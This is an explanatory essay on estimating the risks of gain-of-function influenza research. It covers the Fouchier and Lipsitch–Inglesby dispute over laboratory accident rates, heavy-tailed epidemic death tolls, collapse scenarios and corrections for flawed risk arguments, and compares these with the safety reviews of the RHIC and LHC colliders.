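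Fouchier's smallest reduction, the factor of 2 for transmissibility, is easier to defend. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) compared 240 estimates of influenza transmission and found that results in ferrets explained 66 percent of the variation between subtypes in humans, which makes ferrets an informative but imperfect model. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that this uncertainty also affects the benefits, because the experiments are less useful for predicting pandemics if spread in ferrets is a poor guide to spread in people.

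A more defensible estimate for a facility like the one in Rotterdam might reduce the risk by a factor of 10 for its equipment and training, and by another factor of 10 for the safeguards that depend on someone noticing an exposure. That lowers Lipsitch and Inglesby's range to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per laboratory-year. Both factors are still guesses, but the resulting estimate is at least 30,000 times higher than Fouchier's.

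### What a record of zero accidents can prove

Fouchier treated zero viral infections as evidence that the rate was below one divided by the number of years observed. Zero events can't establish a limit that low. If the true rate is *p* per laboratory-year, the chance of getting through *n* laboratory-years without an infection is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would give only a 5 percent chance of seeing no events. That happens when *pn* is about 3, so:

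**highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of laboratory-years**

If the true rate were 1 in 2,044, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. The rule of three raises the upper limit to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 percent.

Even that figure is too low here, because many of the 2,044 laboratory-years did not involve viruses at BSL-3. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that Fouchier had removed bacterial infections from the numerator but left bacterial laboratories in the denominator. The number of viral BSL-3 laboratory-years is not public. If it was below about 1,530, zero infections is compatible with the 0.2 percent that Lipsitch and Inglesby started from.

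The rule gives an upper limit, but an expected-value calculation needs an average over the plausible rates. If every rate seems equally likely beforehand, the average after *n* years without an infection is about 1 divided by *n*. Fouchier's starting figure would therefore have been a reasonable central estimate if he had used the right number of years, but he mistakenly treated it as an upper limit.

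He also noted that a decade of influenza transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. This is weak evidence of safety, because even if 14 laboratories had each worked for all ten years, that would be only 140 laboratory-years, and under the rule, the infection rate could still be as high as 2 percent a year.

### How an infection becomes an outbreak

The range of 5 to 60 percent for wide spread reflects real differences between viruses and places as well as ignorance. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, simulated what would happen if one worker at a laboratory in Rotterdam became infected. Their model followed individual people through households, schools and workplaces, and they ran each scenario 1,000 times.

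The result depended heavily on the virus's basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. With no control measures, the chance of an outbreak rose from about 25 percent at an R₀ of 1.1 to more than 80 percent when R₀ was above 2. A virus with an R₀ above 1 can still die out, because the first few cases may happen to infect nobody.

Merler and colleagues then added control measures: closing the laboratory, quarantining households, tracing contacts, and closing 90 percent of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. When R₀ was below 1.5, these measures brought the chance of an outbreak below 10 percent. Most contained outbreaks ended after only a few infections. But containment was much less reliable if the virus spread as easily as the 1918 influenza, with an R₀ of 1.8 or more.

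The chance of an outbreak also depended on location. For less transmissible viruses, it was three to four times as high in Paris as in Rotterdam, and three to five times as high in London as in rural Wales. These figures assume a quick and rather ambitious response, which in the main scenario begins three days after the first warning. They leave out vaccines and drugs, which might help if they worked against the new strain.

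At an R₀ above 1.5, up to 5 percent of escapes went undetected if health workers found 60 percent of the cases among close contacts, and up to 15 percent if they found 40 percent. Later writers have sometimes mistaken this 5 to 15 percent for the chance of a pandemic.

### Many laboratories over many years

Klotz, one of those writers, estimated the risk from the whole field in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise* (2019). He searched the literature and found 14 facilities worldwide that had published work on the most worrying influenza viruses since 2012. He then looked for infections that staff had failed to detect or report at the time, because workers who don't know they are infected can carry the pathogen home.

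In the select-agent reports for 2003 to 2017, Klotz found 10 such infections in 4,067 facility-years, or 0.25 percent a year. The chance of at least one release from *N* facilities over *Y* years is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *Y*)**

For 14 facilities over five years, this comes to a 16 percent chance of a release. Klotz assumed that 15 percent of releases would start a pandemic, which makes the field's risk of starting one about 0.5 percent per year, or about 2.4 percent over five years (he gives 2.5).

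Klotz also obtained 187 incident reports that laboratories had sent to NIH. These gave a rate of 1.6 to 2.8 percent per facility-year, roughly five to ten times as high, and he couldn't fully explain the difference. One likely reason is that some facilities began reporting only after a serious accident, so their earlier, safer years are missing from the calculation. He tried to correct for this in his lower figure. Four of the 13 infections were latent tuberculosis, which the workers could not have passed on at that stage.

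| Estimate | Infection or release per laboratory-year | Chance of wide spread | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5–60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Fouchier, own facility | less than 0.0001% | 0.00025–0.003% | less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Klotz in 2015, mostly Gryphon's inputs | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Klotz in 2019, select-agent reports | 0.25% | 15% | 1 in 2,700 |
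| Klotz in 2019, NIH reports | 1.6–2.8% | 15% | 1 in 420 to 1 in 235 |

Klotz's own estimates from 2015 and 2019 differ by a factor of at least 2,000 because he used different data, not because the laboratories changed that much in four years. The 0.4 percent chance of spread came from seasonal influenza, to which many people are partly immune, so it is probably too low for a new virus. The 15 percent assumes that the modified virus spreads between people about as well as a past pandemic strain, but nobody knows whether it does. All ten infections behind his 0.25 percent were bacterial, so Fouchier's objection to using them to predict viral accidents still has some merit.

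### What the accident record leaves out

More complete records would help, but many countries don't require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023). Fear of blame or of losing funding may also discourage workers and laboratories from reporting them. Manheim and Lewis collected 71 incidents from 1975 to 2016, including accidents, weapons programmes and deliberate attacks. An earlier review that searched only the medical literature had found just three of them. Many of the others came to light because an activist group requested university records, mostly in the United States. Manheim and Lewis therefore regard their list as a lower bound, and the large number of American incidents may mainly reflect where records are available.

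Counts of laboratory-acquired infections have kept growing as researchers search more widely. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, counted 712 infections from 2000 to 2024. The three extra years probably don't account for most of the increase. Neither total gives an accident rate, because nobody knows how many laboratory-years it covers. Most of the infections in the 2023 review also have little to do with pandemics. Half were caused by one type of *Salmonella*, and only one was influenza.

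Canada's mandatory system comes closer to providing a rate. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, reported one confirmed and two suspected infections among 1,052 active licences, or up to 0.3 percent per licence. This is close to the American 0.2 percent, which is mildly reassuring about the order of magnitude. But only 71 of the licences were for the class of pathogens that usually requires BSL-3, and the agreement is little evidence about the rate for influenza.

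Under-reporting makes the recorded infection rate too low and the share of recorded accidents that spread too high, because infections that cause no outbreak are the easiest to miss. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 leaks since 1901, of which 80 percent caused cases in the community. Because of under-reporting, the share of all laboratory accidents that spread is lower than that.

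If the number of infections and the chance of spread both come from the same incomplete record, these errors can cancel. Suppose there were ten infections and one caused an outbreak, but only five were recorded, including that one. The record would show half as many infections and twice the chance of spread, so the product would be correct. Lipsitch and Inglesby took the chance of spread from models instead, as did Klotz, so nothing offsets the infections missing from their counts. On this point, their estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

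Blacksell and colleagues list three laboratory escapes of the SARS virus, in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. The first two involved one case each. The Beijing escape led to 11 cases, and the mother of one infected researcher died. One escape in three spread and none became a pandemic, but three is a very small sample. SARS is also easier to contain than influenza, because people develop symptoms before they infect many others, which gives health workers time to find them.

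### The 1977 influenza and COVID-19

Two pandemics may have started with accidents. In 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus that had disappeared about twenty years earlier returned in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It closely resembled strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, so the most likely explanation is that this one had been stored frozen in the intervening years. Some samples also had a trait typical of the weakened viruses used in vaccine development.

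Dhawan and colleagues treat the 1977 influenza pandemic as an accidental laboratory release. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people introduced the virus, but leave open whether it came from a vaccine trial, weapons research or deliberate use. Fouchier correctly replied that laboratories in 1977 had little containment, and that nobody can conclude the virus escaped from an enhanced BSL-3 facility. The 1977 pandemic is good evidence that human handling of a stored influenza virus can start a pandemic, but much weaker evidence about how often modern laboratories start one.

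The origin of COVID-19 is more uncertain. Some people suspect a laboratory accident in Wuhan, while others think the virus reached people from animals without any laboratory involvement. In December 2023, Chatham House described the source as undetermined, and in January 2026, Dhawan and colleagues still classed it as unknown.

To calculate an expected value, the analyst should count an uncertain case as a fraction of an event equal to its probability. Leaving the case out treats its probability as zero, and counting it in full treats it as certain. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that someone gives the 1977 pandemic a 50 percent chance of having come from a laboratory and COVID-19 a 20 percent chance. That makes 0.7 expected laboratory pandemics in about 50 years, or one every 71 years. Someone who gives COVID-19 an 80 percent chance would get 1.3, or one every 38 years. Even this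 large a disagreement about COVID-19 changes the base rate by less than a factor of two, far less than the gap between Fouchier's estimate and those of his critics. The disagreement would matter more to someone who excluded 1977, because the rates would then differ by a factor of four.

These rates are for the whole world, and converting them into a risk per laboratory requires knowing how many laboratories did comparable work, which nobody knows. Even the number of BSL-3 laboratories worldwide is unknown, and most of them don't handle viruses that could cause a pandemic. An accident should also count only towards the rate for the kind of research that caused it. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory but the virus was natural, that would raise the estimated risk of virus research in general without showing that gain-of-function experiments are more dangerous than other work.

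The reasoning can also become circular. Someone might think COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory because laboratory accidents are common, then count COVID-19 as another accident and conclude that accidents are even more common. Only evidence specific to the outbreak, such as the virus's genetics or where the first cases lived, should change the base rate.

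## Estimating how many people a laboratory pandemic could kill

If a highly virulent influenza virus escaped from a laboratory and spread around the world, it might kill anywhere from 20 million to 1.6 billion people. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated this range to supply the last factor in the formula for expected deaths:

**deaths = world population × share infected × share of infected people who die**

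The estimate used a world population of 7 billion. Past influenza pandemics infected about 24 to 38 percent of the world, and nobody has ever stopped an easily transmissible influenza virus from spreading worldwide once it was widespread. The *case-fatality ratio*, the share of infected people who die, is much harder to predict for a new strain. The estimate used 60 percent as the worst case, roughly the ratio among known human cases of H5N1, and 1 percent for a greatly weakened version of the same virus.

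- 7 billion × 24% × 1% = about 17 million, or 20 million when rounded
- 7 billion × 38% × 60% = about 1.6 billion

They estimated the chance of such a pandemic at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year, so the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. These are the corrected figures from a 2015 erratum. The article originally estimated that the pandemic itself would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, and some copies still include that range.

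The highest estimate of the expected death toll is 800 times the lowest. Estimates of the chance of a pandemic vary by a factor of 10, and estimates of the deaths it would cause vary by a factor of 80, mostly because the highest fatality ratio is 60 times the lowest. To get a single expected value, the analyst has to decide how likely each fatality ratio is, and the two sides disagree about those probabilities.

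### How deadly would the virus be?

Fouchier called both the infection rate and the fatality ratio unrealistic. The 60 percent fatality ratio comes from laboratory-confirmed cases that countries reported to the World Health Organization. People with mild infections may never see a doctor, so the true ratio could be much lower.

How much lower depends on how many infections went unnoticed. If 60 of 100 known patients die and nine infections are missed for every one found, the true ratio is 6 percent. For the ratio to be 1 percent, 59 infections would have to be missed for every one found. This isn't impossible, since experts think that the detected cases of H7N9, another bird influenza virus, are a small fraction of the total.

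In their reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby found little evidence that the same is true of H5N1. One research group had estimated that several percent of people in large parts of Asia had caught the virus without symptoms, but influenza specialists rejected how the group used the data. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered the question unsettled but saw no good reason to assume that the ratio was far below 60 percent. Fouchier did not say what ratio he would use instead.

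He also argued that the laboratory viruses had adapted to ferrets, and that viruses adapted to one species often become weaker in others. Vaccine makers have weakened measles and mumps viruses this way. No ferret had died after catching the modified H5N1 virus through the air, but only six had caught it that way, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that zero deaths out of six is compatible with a fatality ratio as high as 46 percent. They added that a more transmissible virus is not always less deadly, and that nobody can know before an experiment whether the resulting virus will be weaker.

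Fouchier's argument is a good reason to lower the estimate. As an example, Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that if only a quarter of the strains from such experiments were deadly and transmissible in people, the expected toll would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which is still 500 to 400,000 deaths per laboratory-year. To reduce the toll a thousandfold in this way, an analyst would have to be 99.9 percent sure that a strain is harmless to people, and results from six ferrets can't justify that much confidence.

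The top of the range is also weak because it combines the highest infection rate with the highest fatality ratio. People would probably go to great lengths to avoid a virus that killed more than half of those it infected, so fewer might catch it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives Gryphon's range for an escaped natural influenza virus, which was much lower, at 4 million to 80 million deaths. For comparison, *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021.

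### Why the worst cases determine the average

Suppose an escaped virus would infect 2 billion people, and an analyst assigns the following probabilities to its fatality ratio. The probabilities are invented.

| Fatality ratio | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 2 million | 1.2 million | 3% |
| 1% | 30% | 20 million | 6 million | 13% |
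| 10% | 8% | 200 million | 16 million | 34% |
| 60% | 2% | 1.2 billion | 24 million | 51% |

The average is about 47 million deaths, although the most likely outcome is 2 million. Half of the expected deaths come from an outcome with a probability of only 2 percent. Ruling that outcome out and moving its probability to the top row would lower the average to 23 million, while giving it a probability of 4 percent would raise the average to 71 million. Nobody has enough evidence to tell a 2 percent chance from a 4 percent one, so the expected toll depends heavily on a number that is close to a guess.

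This pattern is typical of a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a given death toll falls more slowly than exponentially as the toll rises. If it fell exponentially, each additional million deaths would reduce it by the same percentage, and enormous events would soon become practically impossible.

The heaviest tails usually follow a *power law*, at least for large events:

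**chance of at least *x* deaths ∝ 1 ÷ *x*^α**

The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. If α is 1, an epidemic ten times as large is ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds the same amount to the average. If α is less than 1, each range adds more than the one before it, and the average would be infinite if epidemics had no maximum size. The average is finite because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, but it depends on events close to that limit.

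### What past epidemics show

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death tolls for 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death caused about 39 percent of the deaths on the list, and the three largest epidemics caused almost three quarters.

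They estimated an α of about 0.6, which means that an epidemic ten times as large is only about four times as rare. To keep the average finite, they capped the toll at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. Using the fitted curve to account for epidemics larger than any on record raised the average from 4.9 million to 7 million deaths, and from 13.9 million to 20.1 million for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. The tail stayed about as heavy when they changed every death toll by up to 20 percent, or left out up to seven epidemics at random.

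*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found that they don't establish a power law. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fits equally well. It is also heavy-tailed, but it makes the very largest events less likely than a power law does. When Corral simulated epidemics from a log-normal distribution, the simulated data passed the same tests that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law.

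He also criticised the data. The list has only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008, a difference that reflects record-keeping more than disease. One history of epidemics in Spain included ten epidemics missing from the list that killed more than 10,000 people. Leaving out entries at random can't correct for this, because the missing epidemics are mostly smaller ones.

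The laboratory estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. The formula uses the average number of deaths once a virus has spread widely, and Corral calculated a similar figure, the average toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. In the historical record, this is about 21 million. Under his log-normal curve it is about 109 million, and under an uncapped power law with α below 1 it is infinite. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's chance of a pandemic, 21 million would mean 2,100 to 21,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, and 109 million would mean 10,900 to 109,000. Corral thought 109 million looked exaggerated, and warned that such results may depend more on the choice of model than on the data.

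Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger and more recent record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and drugs ended many later epidemics. They measured *intensity*, the number of deaths per year as a share of the world's population, so a slow epidemic ranks lower than a fast one with the same toll. They had usable death tolls for only 182, but these also fitted a power law, with an α of about 0.71. An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore only about five times as rare.

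Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once every 880 years. Their original figure, before a correction in 2023, was 400 years. The laboratory calculation can use historical data to estimate how quickly the probability of a pandemic falls as the death toll rises. It doesn't use the historical frequency, because it has a separate estimate of how often accidents start pandemics.

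There is also a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. An outbreak with an R₀ above 1 can grow until people respond, and their precautions may push the number of new infections per case back down to about one. In the simplest models, outbreak sizes follow a power law with an α of 0.5 when that number is exactly one. Corral found this plausible but thought the model was too simple to settle the matter.

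The studies disagree about how heavy the tail is, but all of them find that a few enormous epidemics cause most of the deaths, which matters more for the laboratory estimate. The average tolls are less useful because the lists include cholera, plague and many local outbreaks, none of which is a good model for a modified influenza virus. Past tolls are also hard to apply to today's larger population. An epidemic that killed the same share of the 2020 population as the Black Death did of the medieval one would kill about 2.7 billion people, but modern medicine and public health might prevent that.

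### Why a record without a catastrophe is misleading

Cirillo and Taleb's list includes five influenza pandemics since 1889:

| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Deaths at the 2020 population |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1 million | 4.6 million |
| 1918 | 58.5 million | 194 million |
| 1957 | 2 million | 5.2 million |
| 1968 | 1 million | 2.1 million |
| 2009 | 0.4 million | 0.4 million |

Adjusted for population, the average is about 41 million deaths, or about 3 million without 1918. Someone who had records of only the other four pandemics would underestimate the average by a factor of 13 and could not detect the mistake from those records.

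Four of the five pandemics in the table killed far fewer than 20 million people, even after the adjustment for population, so Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is not a true minimum. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that a modified virus might have a fatality ratio below 1 percent. But if half of all escaped strains were as mild as the 1968 virus, the average toll would fall by only about half, because the other strains would still account for nearly all of it.

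The same problem affects any small sample from a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose someone observed ten pandemics with the invented probabilities used earlier. There is an 82 percent chance that none would have the 60 percent fatality ratio, and the observed average would then typically be about 24 million deaths, half the true figure of 47 million. If one of the ten did have that ratio, the observed average would be about 140 million, three times the true figure. Over many samples these errors cancel out, but most samples give an average that is too low. For tails as heavy as the one Cirillo and Taleb found, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) warns that the mean is so far from ordinary outcomes that people almost never observe it.

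If the 1977 influenza pandemic came from human handling of a stored virus, it is one of at most a few such pandemics on record, and it was relatively mild. Its death toll is therefore weak evidence about the average toll of a laboratory pandemic. Analysts have to estimate the probability of much higher death tolls from natural epidemics or from assumptions about the virus.

### Illness, economic damage and lost trust

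Deaths are only part of the harm. If 24 to 38 percent of 7 billion people caught the virus, between 1.7 and 2.7 billion would fall ill, and some would have lasting health problems. An analyst can include illness in the total by counting years of healthy life lost.

Suppose each death takes away 30 years of healthy life and each survivor loses a tenth of a year on average (both figures are invented). With a fatality ratio of 1 percent, there are 99 survivors for each death, so illness adds 9.9 years to every 30 lost to death, or about a third. With a fatality ratio of 60 percent, there are fewer survivors than deaths, and illness adds almost nothing. Counting illness therefore matters most for mild pandemics, which contribute least to the expected toll.

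Economic losses are easy to double-count because much of the economic damage during COVID-19 came from restrictions that also saved lives. Marani and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths without such restrictions. An analyst can assume either an uncontrolled pandemic with more deaths or a controlled one with higher economic costs, but shouldn't add the deaths from the first to the costs of the second.

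Some harms would occur only if people knew or suspected that a laboratory was responsible. One is the loss of trust in science, which Lipsitch and Inglesby did not try to quantify. If the public became less willing to accept vaccines or fund safe research, the accident could cause more deaths long after the pandemic had ended. A natural pandemic with the same death toll would have little or no such effect.

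### The chance that civilisation collapses

A pandemic might also do so much damage that civilisation never recovers. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, rates a natural pandemic as very unlikely to be the main cause of extinction, because the disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. But a pandemic could contribute alongside other disasters. Epidemics have destroyed whole societies. By one estimate, diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90 percent of the indigenous population, although they had no immunity and faced several new diseases at once.

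Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that 1 in 10,000 pandemics from research on potential pandemic pathogens would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, a number they called "somewhat arbitrary". It also covers cases in which scientists cause harm on purpose, so it is probably too high for accidents alone.

The effect on the total depends mostly on whether the analyst counts people not yet born. This table starts with the average of 47 million deaths from the invented example and counts collapse as the death of all 7 billion people alive. The figure of a trillion people who would otherwise live in the future is again only for illustration.

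| What the analyst counts | Chance of collapse per pandemic | Expected lives lost per pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths only | not included | 47 million |
| Direct deaths and collapse, people alive now | 1 in 10,000 | 48 million |
| Direct deaths and collapse, future people too | 1 in 10,000 | 148 million |
| Direct deaths and collapse, future people too | 1 in 1,000,000 | 48 million |

The chance of collapse barely changes the expected loss if only people alive today count, but it can triple the loss if future people count too. Assuming more future people would raise it further. The increase almost disappears if the chance of collapse is a hundred times smaller, and no one can tell from the historical record which probability is closer to the truth. An analyst who includes collapse should therefore report the total with and without it. Otherwise, one speculative probability could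 outweigh all the evidence about accidents, infection rates and fatality ratios without readers being able to tell.

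## Allowing for the chance that the risk estimate is wrong

Fouchier estimated that the risk of his laboratory causing an infection that spreads is at most about 3 in 100 billion per year. That figure depends on every step of his argument being correct. The chance that a careful scientist has made a serious mistake is much higher than 3 in 100 billion, so most of the risk may come from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

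Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this idea for disasters that are very unlikely and very large. A calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound, and the full probability must also cover the case where it isn't:

**total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)**

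Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1 in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a billion-to-one accident.

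A small chance of error barely changes a large risk estimate. If there is a 1 percent chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure, 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year, rests on a mistake and that the true risk is zero, the adjusted estimate is 1 percent lower. Even a 90 percent chance of such a mistake would lower it only tenfold, whereas a small chance of error can raise a tiny estimate by a factor of thousands.

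### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a general theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations, any of which can fail. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the bomb was about two to four times as powerful as they predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

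Estimates of how often scientists make such errors are rough. One study suggested that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from two prominent journals, mostly from rounding and copying. Most such errors are harmless, so the rate of fatal flaws could be well below 11 percent, but a rate below one in a million is hard to believe.

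Three months after publishing his argument, Fouchier accepted three criticisms of it as valid in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015). He agreed that his tenfold reduction for equipment and training needed further analysis, that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus, and that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird influenza viruses that laboratories study. He thought the lack of ready vaccines raised the risk only modestly.

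### Correcting Fouchier's figure

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Fouchier's argument fails, and that the true risk is then 1 in 10,000 per year:

- if the argument is sound: 99% × 3 in 100 billion = about 3 in 100 billion
- if it is flawed: 1% × 1 in 10,000 = 1 in a million

The total is about 1 in a million, roughly 33,000 times Fouchier's figure. If the resulting pandemic killed 20 million people, the expected toll would rise from 0.0006 to 20 deaths per year.

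The 1 in 10,000 is a guess, but it seems reasonable because it is the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and close to what Fouchier's own inputs give (about 1 in 12,000) if none of his six reductions works. If only the quarantine failed, his figure would rise 100-fold, but only to 3 in a billion. So "flawed" has to mean here that the argument overlooks something that defeats nearly all the safeguards together. The CDC's mistaken transfers of live samples in 2014 were failures of this kind.

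The table shows the total for other values of the two inputs.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
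| 50% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The totals differ by a factor of 500,000, so the formula can't produce a precise estimate. But even the lowest total is more than 30 times Fouchier's figure. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 when his argument is flawed, his figure is right to within a factor of two only if the chance of a flaw is below about 1 in 3 million. Nobody can be that sure of an argument that includes three round-number assumptions.

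The analyst should first correct any flaws that critics have found in the estimate, and use the formula only to allow for undiscovered ones. Giving Fouchier less credit for his safeguards produced a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. Allowing for a 1 percent chance that the true risk is 1 in 10,000 doubles the lower figure and raises the upper one by about 10 percent. The correction matters much less once the analyst has removed certainty that the evidence doesn't support.

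### The particle collider reviews

Physicists had a similar dispute in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth by making a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" these disasters. They also had evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing comparable collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, which puts an upper limit on the risk.

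*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) noted that the first version of the review had described a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The revised version's most cautious limit was 1 in 100,000 over ten years, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. A second group's main limit, 1 in 50 million, allows up to 120. These are upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. Kent doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. After his criticism, Jaffe and Busza's group removed the reassuring descriptions and said it was not trying to decide what limit was acceptable.

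The second group's argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere, far more than the risk the argument was supposed to limit. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw in the case for its safety, which was that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The episode suggests that safety arguments have a fairly high chance of being flawed, but in this case the estimated risk remained tiny after the correction.

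The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine near Geneva, changed repeatedly. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 others suggested that the LHC might make one every second if space had hidden dimensions. A 2003 safety study concluded that such black holes would evaporate, but a 2004 paper described evaporation as an open question. By 2008 the safety case relied mainly on the survival of very dense stars, which would have trapped any dangerous black holes that cosmic rays created. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, notes that physicists presented each new argument with the same conviction as the one it replaced.

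The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found "no conceivable danger" from black holes. Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the group, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number. But the physicists had strengthened their case by adding arguments that would still limit the risk if an earlier one failed. If two arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Biologists could strengthen a laboratory's safety case in the same way if the second argument doesn't reuse the first one's accident data or assumptions.

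Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026) reports that RHIC made its final collisions on 6 February 2026. The collider's 25 years without a catastrophe hardly test the risk estimates, since a risk of 1 in 50 million would almost certainly have produced the same record.

### Why the expected loss isn't infinite

Science policy writer Roger Pielke Jr. argues that RHIC's risk-benefit calculation was simple because any non-zero chance of apocalypse made the expected harm infinite. If that were true, nobody would need to estimate the probability, because every value above zero would give the same answer.

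The claim proves too much, because almost any action has some conceivable chance of contributing to the end of the world, and so does refusing to act. Cancelling a collider, for example, might prevent a discovery that would have saved everyone. If both options have an infinite expected loss, the calculation can't rank them.

The loss from human extinction is also finite if measured in lives. Kent counted up to 10¹⁷ future lives, assuming about 10 billion people alive at any time for the next billion years. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of losing them all is an expected loss of a thousandth of a life. So the probability still matters, even when the analyst counts future generations. Pielke doesn't extend his claim to pathogen research, which he calls far more complex because its potential benefits are also large.

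### When the correction exaggerates a risk

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", that if tiny probabilities matter, someone could block almost any activity by claiming it might cause a big enough disaster. The model-error formula seems to make this easier, because nobody can prove that an argument has no flaws.

Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects this to the end of the world, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post, makes a similar point about lotteries. A lottery may be rigged, but this possibility doesn't improve Bob's chance of winning unless there's reason to think it is rigged in his favour. Doubt about an argument should raise the estimated risk only if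 the argument's possible errors would mostly lead it to understate the risk.

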